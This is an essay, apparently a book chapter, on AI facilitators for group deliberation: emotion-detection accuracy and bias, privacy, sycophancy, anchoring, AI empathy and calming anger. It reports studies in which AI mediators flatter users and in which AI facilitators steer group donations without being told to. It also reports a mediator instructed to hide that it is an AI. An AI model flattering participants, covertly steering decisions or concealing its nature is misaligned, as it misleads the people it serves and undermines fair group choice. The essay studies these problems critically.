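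Another problem is proxy bias, the subject of *Reading Smiles* (2025), in which a model relies on a visible feature that often accompanies an emotion rather than on something more closely tied to it. In April 2026, researchers were still asking *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026). Better models will presumably struggle less, but Barrett's objection would still apply to them. If people scowl for many reasons, even a perfect description of a scowl won't show why a person is scowling.

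### Observers' labels and people's own

Text has the same gap between expression and feeling, and its measured size depends on whose judgment researchers use as the standard. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' ratings closely match those of human raters. Models do much worse when their readings are compared with what writers reported feeling.

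In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion. They blanked out the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. In one post, someone who had just got a part in a film was "afraid" because they couldn't act and the director didn't know. GPT-4o guessed the exact word 31% of the time. When the researchers also accepted words with the same mix of basic emotions, such as "angry" for "furious", it scored 39%. With four similar examples, it reached 44%.

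These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, since several words can fit one blank. The researchers took 213 posts where GPT-4o and the writer disagreed and showed both words to three experts on emotion, without revealing which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. So the model's guesses were plausible, but plausible guesses can still be wrong about what someone feels. The models also tended to soften what people felt, predicting "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". A facilitator that did this to the angry woman would understate the anger she wants the others to hear.

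In Li, Zhou and colleagues' *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), 123 Americans labelled 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five LLMs and several groups of strangers then labelled the same posts. The researchers compared these labels with the posters' own using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses emotions or names wrong ones. The LLMs scored 0.40. Strangers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. On average across the categories, the LLMs found half of the emotions that posters had chosen, and only 38% of the emotions they named were right.

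People generally did worse than the LLMs, but people similar to the author matched or beat them on some emotions, including grief and sadness. A facilitator at the maternity-ward meeting would especially need to recognize these two feelings. In an experiment with an AI mediator, model and human labels also agreed only weakly for fear and sadness.

All the models in these two studies are at least two years old. Larger models did better within every family that Shu and colleagues tested, so today's models would probably score higher. But giving GPT-4o about a thousand more words of each post made no difference, and telling models to reason step by step generally made them worse. Some of what people feel may not appear in what they write.

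### Measuring emotion across a whole debate

Researchers can also use detectors to describe a debate rather than one person's feelings. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (October 2026), Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested several open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run, for measuring two sets of qualities. The first is the traditional set that theorists associate with Habermas, including rationality and civility. The second covers forms of communication that critics such as Young and Sanders wanted deliberation to allow, including emotionality and storytelling. The researchers then applied the model with the best balance of performance, size and efficiency to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X.

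Public speakers were mostly civil, rational, constructive and concerned with the common good. Ordinary users engaged more with each other, joked more, expressed more negative emotion and were more often uncivil. A system that measured only rationality and civility would have rated the public speakers as better deliberators and missed much of what ordinary users contributed.

Frey and colleagues conclude that LLMs can reliably capture the second set of qualities, although these are rarer and the clues are often subtle. But reliability can vary a lot between categories, and so can human agreement about the right answer. *Can We Use Automated Approaches to Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?* (Stolwijk and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automatic measures on 3,862 comments from YouTube and Twitter. Transformers and generative AI generally beat older methods such as word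 lists. The study's appendix, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, reports agreement between the human coders as alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Category | Comments on which coders agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 84% | 0.67 |
| Interactivity (responding to others) | 80% | 0.56 |
| Rationality | 70% | 0.23 |

Coders agreed on rationality 70% of the time, but the alpha implies that coders guessing at random, with the same mix of labels, would have agreed about 61% of the time. A model can't be very accurate about rationality if people can't agree on what it is. Rude comments are much easier to identify than rational ones.

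Storytelling poses a different problem because it can be rare. The classifiers in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* found it in only 0.8% of the arguments in one collection. If that figure is right, a useless detector that labeled every argument "no story" would be about 99% accurate. For rare categories, more useful measures are the share of real cases a detector finds and the share of its flags that are right.

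Random errors also matter less in Frey and colleagues' study than they would for a facilitator. If a detector misjudges public speakers and ordinary users equally often, it can still show which group expresses more negative emotion. But a facilitator has to respond to one person at a time, so each error affects the person it misjudges.

### Whose feelings detectors get wrong

The clearest evidence that error rates differ between groups concerns dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied Los Angeles tweets written in General American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. For the tweets with the most AAVE features, the labels treated as correct came only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Among tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion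 classifier, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. GPT-based models also had false-alarm rates more than twice as high for AAVE.

Swearing seems to explain much of the gap. Profanity influenced the models and the annotators who didn't speak AAVE more than it influenced the annotators who did. "You're a fool" can be an insult in one community and a joke in another. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators spoke the dialect, so the exact figures could be inaccurate. But the gap is large, and it matches an old stereotype of Black people as angry, which a model could easily learn from its training data.

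Errors by gender are harder to summarize because the studies measure different things. *Angry men, sad women*, cited in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), found that LLMs follow gender stereotypes when they attribute emotions. A facilitator whose model associates women with sadness could misread the woman's complaint about the midwife as grief and offer sympathy when she wants somebody held accountable. According to TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025), a study of over 24,000 German comments about male and female politicians found that models caught open insults well but often missed stereotyping and discrimination. A moderator with this weakness would flag a furious reply to a sexist remark but miss the remark itself.

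In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a large Meta Llama model to identify emotions while answering as different kinds of people. With no assigned identity, it recognized surprise 41.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human participants. Its accuracy fell to 17.2% when it answered as a woman and 6.7% when it answered as a Black person, while real people's accuracy varied much less between groups. This suggests that telling an AI facilitator to "see things from her point of view" could make it worse at recognizing what a woman feels, although the study didn't measure how well the model reads women or Black people.

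Cultural differences probably cause similar errors, since communities have different norms about how openly to show feeling. In Li and colleagues' study, giving LLMs the writer's demographic details improved their labels only slightly.

There is much less evidence on disability, and comparable error rates are hard to find. There is good reason to expect errors, because Parkinson's disease can make a face less mobile, some autistic people express emotion in ways that others misread, and a stroke can weaken one side of the face. In 2022 some engineers built a separate facial-expression system for stroke patients, which suggests they thought ordinary systems were inadequate. Since nearly any group may include disabled people, an organizer has little basis for using face or voice detection until somebody measures these errors.

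### Ten flags in sixty messages

Even a detector with fairly good scores can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the twelve residents continue their discussion by text and write 60 messages, six of them angry. The detector catches 80% of the angry messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
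| Not angry | 5.4 | 48.6 | 54 |
| Total | 10.2 | 49.8 | 60 |

The detector flags about ten messages, of which 4.8 / (4.8 + 5.4), or 47%, are angry. Messages that aren't angry are nine times as common as angry ones, so even a low error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the angry ones. Overall, the detector classifies 89% of messages correctly, which is slightly worse than if it had never flagged anything.

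Suppose the facilitator replies to every flag with "You sound angry about this." In 60 messages it does so about ten times, and about five of those replies go to people who aren't angry. One of them is the man with the budget, who wrote, "These figures are wrong. Please check them." If he lets the remark stand, the others may start to read his messages as angry. If he denies it, he uses up time and may sound defensive. He may also get annoyed at the facilitator, and the detector will then correctly flag his next message as angry. The detector has probably also missed one resident who is angry, so that resident gets no reply.

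SpanEmo's error rates would make this much worse. If it falsely flagged 25% of the other messages, only about a quarter of its flags would be right. If two residents each wrote ten calm messages, one in General American English and the other in AAVE, it would falsely flag two or three of the first resident's messages and six of the second's. After the facilitator had remarked on the AAVE speaker's anger six times, the other residents would probably think of that person as the angry one. The mock-jury experiments suggest that this could reduce a Black speaker's influence.

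The developer could make the detector stricter. If it caught 50% of the angry messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about four messages, three of them angry, and miss the other three angry ones. No setting avoids both kinds of error, so it makes sense to choose the setting by what the facilitator will do with a flag. If a flag only makes the facilitator reread the message to check that the group hasn't skipped its point, a false alarm does little harm. If a flag leads it to name someone's anger in public, or ask them to tone it down, five mistakes in one evening is far too many.

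### Asking people instead

The facilitator could ask a participant what they feel instead of guessing, whether in front of the group, by private message, or through an anonymous poll. Each of these interrupts the discussion. Silent inference takes none of the participant's time, which is probably its main attraction.

Inferring emotion intrudes on privacy more than asking about it, because people choose what to reveal when they answer a question but may reveal grief or fear in their voice without knowing it. Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, describes a partial remedy. Conventional classroom detectors send sensitive data to central servers, but this one processes it on each student's own phone or laptop. It had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, so local processing needn't reduce accuracy much.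 However, it protects people mainly from whoever runs the server. The twelve residents may mind more that the facilitator knows how they feel, or that their neighbours could find out.

Consent is also difficult when a system observes a whole conversation. The project behind the climate study plans to let bots join online debates, and Leibniz-HBI's *Communicative AI and Deliberative Quality* explains that the public speakers who start those debates will have consented. People who reply to them may not have. The law also limits emotion recognition in some settings.

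Neither asking people how they feel nor silently inferring it is clearly better for candour. People who have to answer in front of their neighbours may say they are fine when they aren't, and an employee is unlikely to tell a facilitator that she is afraid of her boss if the boss is in the room. Silent inference doesn't require anyone to admit anything, but people who know that a system is scoring their feelings can hide them, and may become guarded about everything else too. Asking privately, with a clear promise about who will see the answer, is probably the best way to get an honest one, though this is an educated guess rather than an experimental result.

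Asking participants what they feel looks more accurate than using a detector, partly because researchers judge detectors against people's own reports. Some people can't name what they feel, and others realize only later that they were angry. But participants can also explain what a feeling is about and correct the facilitator if it misunderstands.

The wording of the facilitator's question matters, because "Are you angry?" repeats most of the detector's guess. "Is there anything about this proposal that the group hasn't understood?" makes no claim about the person, so it does little harm if the detector was wrong. It would also help to ask everyone this question at some point, including people the detector hasn't flagged. A resident who has been silent all evening gives a text detector nothing to analyze, and a camera little more, but might answer a private question. If they say "I'd rather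 not say", the facilitator should not press them.

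## Acknowledging feelings without flattery or false inclusion

When the woman at the maternity-ward meeting says she is angry, the facilitator doesn't have to guess what she feels, but it still has to respond. LLMs are good at writing responses that make people feel heard, but they also tend to affirm people too readily. A group can also believe its AI facilitator has included everyone when participation is no more equal than before.

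### Four replies to an angry speaker

The facilitator could reply in any of these ways:

- **Acknowledgement:** "You're angry that there was no midwife that night, and that nobody has explained why."
- **Agreement:** "You're right, the authority let you down."
- **Praise:** "Thank you for such a brave and powerful story."
- **Displayed sympathy:** "I'm so sorry. It breaks my heart to hear that."

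Only the acknowledgement leaves the residents' questions open. If the facilitator agrees with her, it tells the group that the authority was at fault, which the residents haven't decided yet. If it calls her brave, it rates her contribution, and the man who then reads out the budget figures may notice that he gets no such praise. If it expresses sympathy, it claims to have something like human feelings.

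A facilitator can easily slip from acknowledging a feeling to agreeing with it. A facilitator who says "You're right to be angry" is agreeing that the anger is justified, even though the phrase sounds like acknowledgement. "Your feelings are valid" could mean that anyone might feel that way after such a night, or that the authority did wrong, and the woman and the man will probably hear it differently. The facilitator can check a sentence by asking whether the man could accept it as accurate without changing his mind about the ward. He can accept that she is angry about the midwife, but perhaps not that the authority let her down.

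### Do people feel heard by an AI?

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation they were dealing with, and sent each of them a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI, whoever had written it. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people who got correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by the AI and the humans, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out.

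Later studies mostly find the same two effects, which *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes as separate judgements of the reply and of its source. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people rated answers to medical questions from an online forum and gave the highest empathy scores to chatbot answers they believed a doctor had written.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human by giving people AI-written replies and telling some of them that a human was the author. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, recipients found the supposedly human replies more empathetic. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, attribute this gap to two parts of empathy, sharing a person's feelings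 and caring about them. The label seems to have less effect on the third part, understanding what the person feels. This is encouraging for a facilitator that says it is an AI, because acknowledging people's feelings means showing that it understands them.

Whether advice is labeled as human or AI doesn't always matter much. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They rated GPT-4 better at detecting the advisee's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), and the label made no significant difference. But the raters were bystanders, not people who needed the advice, and the researchers had picked the GPT-4 texts that sounded most human.

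People may also prefer not to get empathy from an AI, even if they like it when they do. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people in four experiments chose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, and the labels were always true. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time, depending on the experiment, yet felt more heard by the AI. The AI's lead was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when the human writers were student assistants, but only 0.21 when they were people selected for their empathy, including trained crisis responders. It was 0.26 in the last experiment, where people described events from their own lives and the human writers were strangers recruited online. People rated only the replies they had chosen, so part of the AI's lead may come from people choosing it when they expected it to do well.

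An AI can be comforting partly because people don't expect it to judge them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after small slights, such as rudeness. People feared an AI's judgement less than a human's, and its empathy exceeded their low expectations. In a meeting, the woman would still have eleven neighbours judging her, so she would probably get this benefit only in private messages.

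None of these experiments put the AI in a group, where everyone also reads what the facilitator says to everyone else. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes responses that follow a formula, and a formula that comforts one reader may sound hollow to a group that sees it repeatedly.

### What sycophancy does in a group

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, can make a dispute harder to settle when the AI is a mediator. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), a system built on GPT-4o prepared 20 students for a dispute among roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours, and professional mediators prepared another 18. The AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators, and students often said it was "too positive".

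The students also rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. Preparation is supposed to make people more flexible, so the rise with the AI is a bad sign. But with so few students, the difference could be due to chance, and the affirmation may not have caused it.

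A separate LLM module already checked every message before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6% of them. A single friendly sentence is rarely a problem, so checking messages one at a time misses the pattern. Bergen and Kraus then made the checker stricter and told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask what happens if a roommate sees things completely differently. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%.

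This shows that developers can reduce sycophancy with fairly simple instructions, but doing so may limit how much users come to trust the AI. Students' trust in the mediator rose by 0.67 points with the first version. With the second, it rose by 0.41 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suggest that people who are used to flattering chatbots may find a less flattering one jarring. They don't report whether the second version made students more flexible, which was the reason for the change.

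A sycophantic system with one user only has to agree with that person. The twelve residents disagree with each other, so it could affirm each speaker in turn, telling the woman that safety must come first and the man that the town can't spend money it doesn't have. If it does this in front of everyone, people will soon stop believing it. If it does this in private messages, people won't find out, and both speakers may go into the vote thinking the neutral facilitator is on their side, which would make it harder for either of them to compromise.

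Flattery also favours the majority, even if the facilitator flatters everyone at the same rate. Suppose seven residents favour closing the ward and five oppose it, each sends five messages, and the facilitator replies to all 60. If it affirms 36.6% of them, supporters of closure get about 13 affirmations and opponents about 9. At 16.8%, the figures are about 6 and 4. No individual has been treated unfairly, but an undecided resident sees the facilitator affirm one side more often. If affirmation encourages people to speak again, the gap will grow.

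Acknowledging a feeling does less harm than endorsing it, because saying "you're worried that the town will run out of money" doesn't tell anyone that the worry is justified.

### The charity experiment

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the best evidence on whether groups that feel included by an AI facilitator have actually been included. In November 2025, they put 879 people into groups of three, identified only by animal names. In each of three rounds, the members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and divided it again. The group's decision was the average of their final answers. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to these decisions, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

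The first study had 204 participants and compared three LLMs, each with the same short instruction to help the group agree. The second had 675 and compared having no facilitator with using one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. One version mainly summarized. The other watched for problems, such as hasty agreement or a member who had gone quiet, and usually responded with a question. The table gives the second study's results, with averages per round.

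| | No facilitator | Summarizer | Problem-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Members' messages | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' message counts) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Members' words, all three together | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
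| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus, which had little room to rise because at least half the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. With a facilitator, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without one, and members wrote slightly fewer messages. The summarizer wrote more than the three members of its group combined.

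Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and 196 of them mentioned inclusion when explaining why, saying for example that it "made sure everyone was heard". Inclusion was the second most common reason for each version, after recaps for the summarizer and questions for the problem-spotter. Participants who preferred no facilitator never mentioned inclusion, and mostly said their group already agreed.

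Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, because they measured inclusion by counting messages. A facilitator could leave those counts unchanged and still get members to answer each other, which the problem-spotter tried to do 341 times. Perhaps participants noticed a real improvement that the researchers didn't measure. But participants' ratings of whether they felt heard didn't rise either. The paper also says people trusted the process more in the facilitated conditions, but its questionnaire has no question about trust.

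### How repeating a proposal moved money

The last row of the table shows the most worrying result. Neither facilitator was instructed to favour or oppose any charity, and the summarizer was told not to suggest amounts. Yet groups with a facilitator gave noticeably less to the Global Fund for Women. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave relatively more to an animal-welfare charity than groups with no AI.

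Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that the facilitators did this by repeating participants' proposals, including extreme ones. A casually typed number looks more official in a facilitator's recap and becomes an anchor, a starting point from which other participants adjust too little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three members want to give the women's fund 40%, 30% and 5%. The average is 25%. The facilitator says, "One suggestion is 5%. How do the others feel about that?" If the other two move a fifth of the way towards it, to 33% and 25%, the average falls to 21%. The facilitator has said nothing false and offered no opinion, but the fund has lost four percentage points. If the third member had wanted 80%, repeating that figure would have helped the fund. This would explain why the largest shifts tended to involve the charities on which people differed most,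 since the facilitator has more extreme proposals to repeat for those charities.

In one transcript from the first study, a group had to choose among two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. Bear suggested 40%, 40% and 20%. Alligator had given everything to the animals but added that this could "definitely change". The facilitator restated both splits and later asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans. It then asked the members who hadn't answered, until all three agreed. About a minute and a half passed between Alligator's message and the last yes.

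The facilitator twice asked whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans, and Bear had offered to move to 50% before the facilitator proposed the split. This group might have reached the same outcome without help. We can't tell from one transcript, which is why the comparison with unfacilitated groups matters.

That comparison is fairly convincing about the women's fund. The researchers call the steering analysis exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a shift. But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, and 18 tests would produce even one such result by chance less than 2% of the time.

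The explanation is less certain than the result. If repetition alone explained the shift, the summarizer should have caused the larger one, since restating was its main job, but the problem-spotter did. Researchers could test the idea by comparing a facilitator that repeats members' numbers with one that never mentions a number. We also know only that the facilitator changed groups' decisions, not whether groups decided better without it.

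The setting was also unlike the maternity-ward meeting. Participants talked for five minutes, had the same information, and had nothing personal to lose. The study didn't test a human facilitator, who might also repeat extreme proposals. In a longer meeting with real conflict, the steering could be weaker because people hold firmer views, or stronger because the facilitator has more time to repeat proposals.

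Acknowledging a feeling also repeats it. If the woman and the man each speak three times, and the facilitator restates all of her remarks but only one of his, the residents hear her concern six times and his four times. Each restatement may be accurate, so a developer should count restatements by side as well as check their wording. When residents propose figures, the facilitator can list all of them or none. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* describes a facilitator that developed its own rules from transcripts of earlier meetings. Those rules came to favour asking a focused question over suggesting figures that might anchor the group.

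### Does "I understand how you feel" deceive?

Some people object to any expression of empathy from an AI, however balanced. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. "I understand how you feel" tells a listener that the speaker shares her feeling, or has had one like it, and cares.
2. An AI system has no feelings and cares about nobody.
3. So the sentence gives her a false belief.
4. The system's makers know this, and let it say such things because people like them.
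5. Giving someone a belief you know is false, because it is useful to you, is deception.

Wenger and colleagues accept step 2 and note that other writers have drawn the conclusion. They also describe a related worry, that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows recipients that they matter. Soliya, a facilitated-dialogue organization, advises its facilitators that AI can mimic empathy but not embody it, and that it can't make people feel truly heard. The experiments contradict this last point if it is a claim about what people feel. But Soliya may mean that being heard requires somebody to do the hearing, which a questionnaire couldn't refute.

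One reply is that only the recipient's comfort matters, regardless of what, if anything, the source feels. This might be enough for a lonely person, but it seems weak for a facilitator, whose job isn't to comfort people. It would also justify comforting lies. And the label experiments suggest that some of the comfort depends on believing that the source shares the feeling and cares, a belief that is false according to the objection.

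A better reply is that step 3 is false because nobody is fooled. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants found it meaningful when a chatbot recognized and acknowledged what they felt, without believing that it felt anything or cared about them. If the residents see the facilitator the same way, its sympathy doesn't deceive them. But some people may be less clear about this. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though the replies were accurately labeled. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may really have believed that it made more effort.

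One can also deny step 1, because "understand" has a weaker meaning that doesn't require shared experience. A doctor who has never given birth can understand what a patient is afraid of, and perhaps an AI can too. But the woman can't tell which meaning the facilitator intends, and the warmer one is the more natural reading.

The objection seems mostly right about displayed sympathy, but acknowledgement mostly escapes it. "You're angry that there was no midwife" describes the participant, not whoever says it, so it is equally true from a neighbour or a machine. Acknowledgement works without misleading anyone, so a designer can have the facilitator avoid sentences that claim an inner life.

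| Instead of | The facilitator could say |
|---|---|
| "I understand how you feel." | "You've said you're angry that there was no midwife. Have I got that right?" |
| "I'm heartbroken for you." | "Would you like to go on, or stop for a moment?" |
| "I really care about getting this right." | "I've put the missing midwife on the list of questions to answer before the vote." |
| "What a powerful point!" | "You've raised the safety of the road. Does anyone know more about it?" |

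These replies could sound cold after a woman's story about a birth that went wrong. "That must have been frightening" is a reasonable compromise, because it describes her rather than the facilitator, and she can correct it. The facilitator can also leave room for people who do have feelings, by waiting before it returns to the agenda if a neighbour looks ready to speak. It probably shouldn't ask the whole room to comfort her, because if nobody responded, the silence would be painful.

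Wording matters less than whether people know they're talking to a machine. Bergen and Kraus' system was instructed to introduce itself as the student's mediator without mentioning AI, and to say it was an AI only if the student asked. Someone who doesn't know they're talking to an AI won't know to discount its "I understand", however carefully the designer worded the rest of the sentence.

### Feeling heard and uptake

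The woman can feel heard by the facilitator even if the other residents don't consider what she said. Conversely, the residents might question her closely, check what she said, and then vote for closure. She could go home furious, although they had considered everything she told them.

Researchers usually measure feeling heard by asking people to rate a statement. In the charity experiment, ratings were already so high without a facilitator that there was little room for improvement. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* compared two kinds of AI facilitator in different sets of groups. The average rating was 4.35 with one and 4.40 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the score for reported friction and anger was lower with the second (1.42, compared with 1.60).

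Questions about feeling heard are often vague. Wenger and colleagues' score combines feeling comforted, cared for and validated, but a person can feel all three without having been understood. Parisi and colleagues asked about being heard "during the discussion", so a participant could have been thinking of the facilitator. It would be better to ask each participant privately, in separate questions, whether the facilitator understood her and whether the other participants did. If only the first rating rises, the facilitator has listened well but has not helped the participants listen to one another.

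Evidence of uptake has to come from the other people in the room. In one method, a coder works from the transcript. Before seeing how the discussion went, the coder lists the distinct points each person made, then marks a point as taken up if another member asked about it, used it in an argument, or gave a reason for rejecting it. The facilitator's restatements don't count, and neither do replies like "good point". Suppose a woman made three points: there was no midwife, the road is dangerous, and nobody has answered for what happened. If the other residents discussed the first two and ignored the third, her score is two out of three, regardless of how she felt about the discussion.

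A second method tests what the others learned. After the meeting, each resident writes down what the woman was most concerned about, and she marks which answers are right without seeing who wrote them. This also catches cases where people considered her point but didn't say so, which the transcript would miss. It can't distinguish people who weighed her point from people who only remembered it, so it works best together with the first method.

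Changed votes are a poor measure of uptake, because people can consider a point properly and still reject it. Message counts are also poor, because a resident can speak often and still be ignored. Fairness depends on whether uptake differs between people for reasons other than the quality of their points. If the woman's points about the road are as good as the man's about the budget, but the residents take up far fewer of them, the facilitator has something to fix, even if both people rate it five out of five.

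## Calming anger

If a woman at a meeting about a maternity ward shouts at a man with the budget and he shouts back, the other residents may stop considering what either of them says. The facilitator could try to calm them, and a 2026 experiment suggests that an AI can get an annoyed person to write less angrily. It is harder to decide whether it should, because the group can see from her anger that she thinks somebody wronged her, and a calmer version of her message may leave that out.

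### Five ways to calm a discussion

Telling people to calm down rarely works, but a facilitator has other options:

- Slow the pace. It can propose a break, or have people speak in turn. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025), in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, describe an AI agent that slows hasty decisions and gives people back their turns to speak.
- Reframe a remark as an interest, meaning what the person needs rather than what they demand. "You'll close that ward over my dead body" becomes "You want to be sure nobody here gives birth without a midwife."
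- Propose a trade-off: "Would you consider closure if the authority kept a midwife on call in town?"
- Reword a harsh message, or suggest a rewording, before anyone else reads it.
- Prompt the person privately: "Do you want to send this as it is?"

All five differ from content moderation. Cho and colleagues point out that moderation usually removes messages after a quarrel has started and rarely deals with the disagreement behind it. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) also investigates whether an LLM can follow an online quarrel and help end it, rather than only judge which messages are harmful.

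The five methods also differ in how much of the complaint they keep. A break leaves it intact. The reframed remark keeps the woman's concern for safety but drops her defiance, and the trade-off changes the subject to what she would accept. A private prompt leaves the decision to her and spares her embarrassment. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, participants rated the public facilitator as more usable than the private one. But its messages were about candidates, and a public message about somebody's temper would probably be much less welcome.

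### An AI mediator and an annoyed seller

The most direct evidence on calming anger comes from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They negotiated over the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, and either side could walk away. Sellers first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and could earn a bonus for getting what they valued.

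GPT-4o always played the buyer. Earlier disputes of this kind had usually collapsed when a seller answered a buyer's anger with more anger, and many human buyers never got angry. The researchers randomly gave each seller an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were online recruits with no required training, and they read the same instructions as the AI. The instructions were to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in over personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands, or if a party asked. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to step in from one to ten after each message, and a larger version wrote a response if the rating was above seven.

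| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after | 0.24, then 0.18 | No significant fall | No significant fall |
| Chances to step in that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | |
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |

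GPT-4.1 scored each message by dividing one point among anger, fear, sadness, joy, compassion, surprise and a neutral category. It gave "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. Negative emotion is the sum of anger, fear and sadness. Hale and Gratch compared what sellers wrote just before and just after each of the mediator's messages. For disputes without a mediator, the small GPT-5 model marked where it would have stepped in. Comparing the two sets of disputes is sensible because people often cool down a little after their angriest message even without a mediator.

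The scores fell by a quarter with the AI, but they measure how the sellers wrote rather than how they felt. The average score was also low to begin with, so most sellers were probably closer to irritated than enraged. In an analysis of anger alone, the difference between the conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

The scores also match human judgement better for some emotions than for others. Hale and Gratch had at least four people rate each of 50 of the sellers' messages. GPT-4.1's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The anger score is therefore a fair guide to how a message comes across, but the fear score, which also counts towards the total, is close to useless.

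The AI's calming effect didn't clearly produce more agreements. Fewer disputes collapsed with the AI than with the human mediators, but each condition had only about 50 disputes, so the data are consistent with the AI doing anywhere from 30 percentage points better to eight points worse.

The AI's proposed trade-offs may explain why the sellers' language softened. The AI would typically propose that the buyer post a brief apology while the seller removed a review and gave 20% store credit. The human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise. A specific offer gives an angry seller something to answer besides an accusation, and the answer ("I could do 10%") contains little anger, even if the seller is still angry. Hale and Gratch also think that attending to interests moves people from entrenched positions to problem solving. But the AI also did more active listening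 than the humans, and its messages typically did about three things at once while theirs did one. To find out whether the trade-offs softened the language, researchers could test an AI mediator that isn't allowed to propose them.

A facilitator has reasons to avoid this technique even if it works. Asking about a midwife on call assumes the closure will go ahead, so it could steer the residents. Hale and Gratch note that LLMs may naturally lean towards "evaluative" mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. Suggesting solutions is easier to defend when either party can refuse the deal, but a resident who loses the vote can't refuse the outcome. The woman also wants somebody to answer for what happened that night, and her neighbours can't give her that as part of a deal.

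### Rewording heated messages

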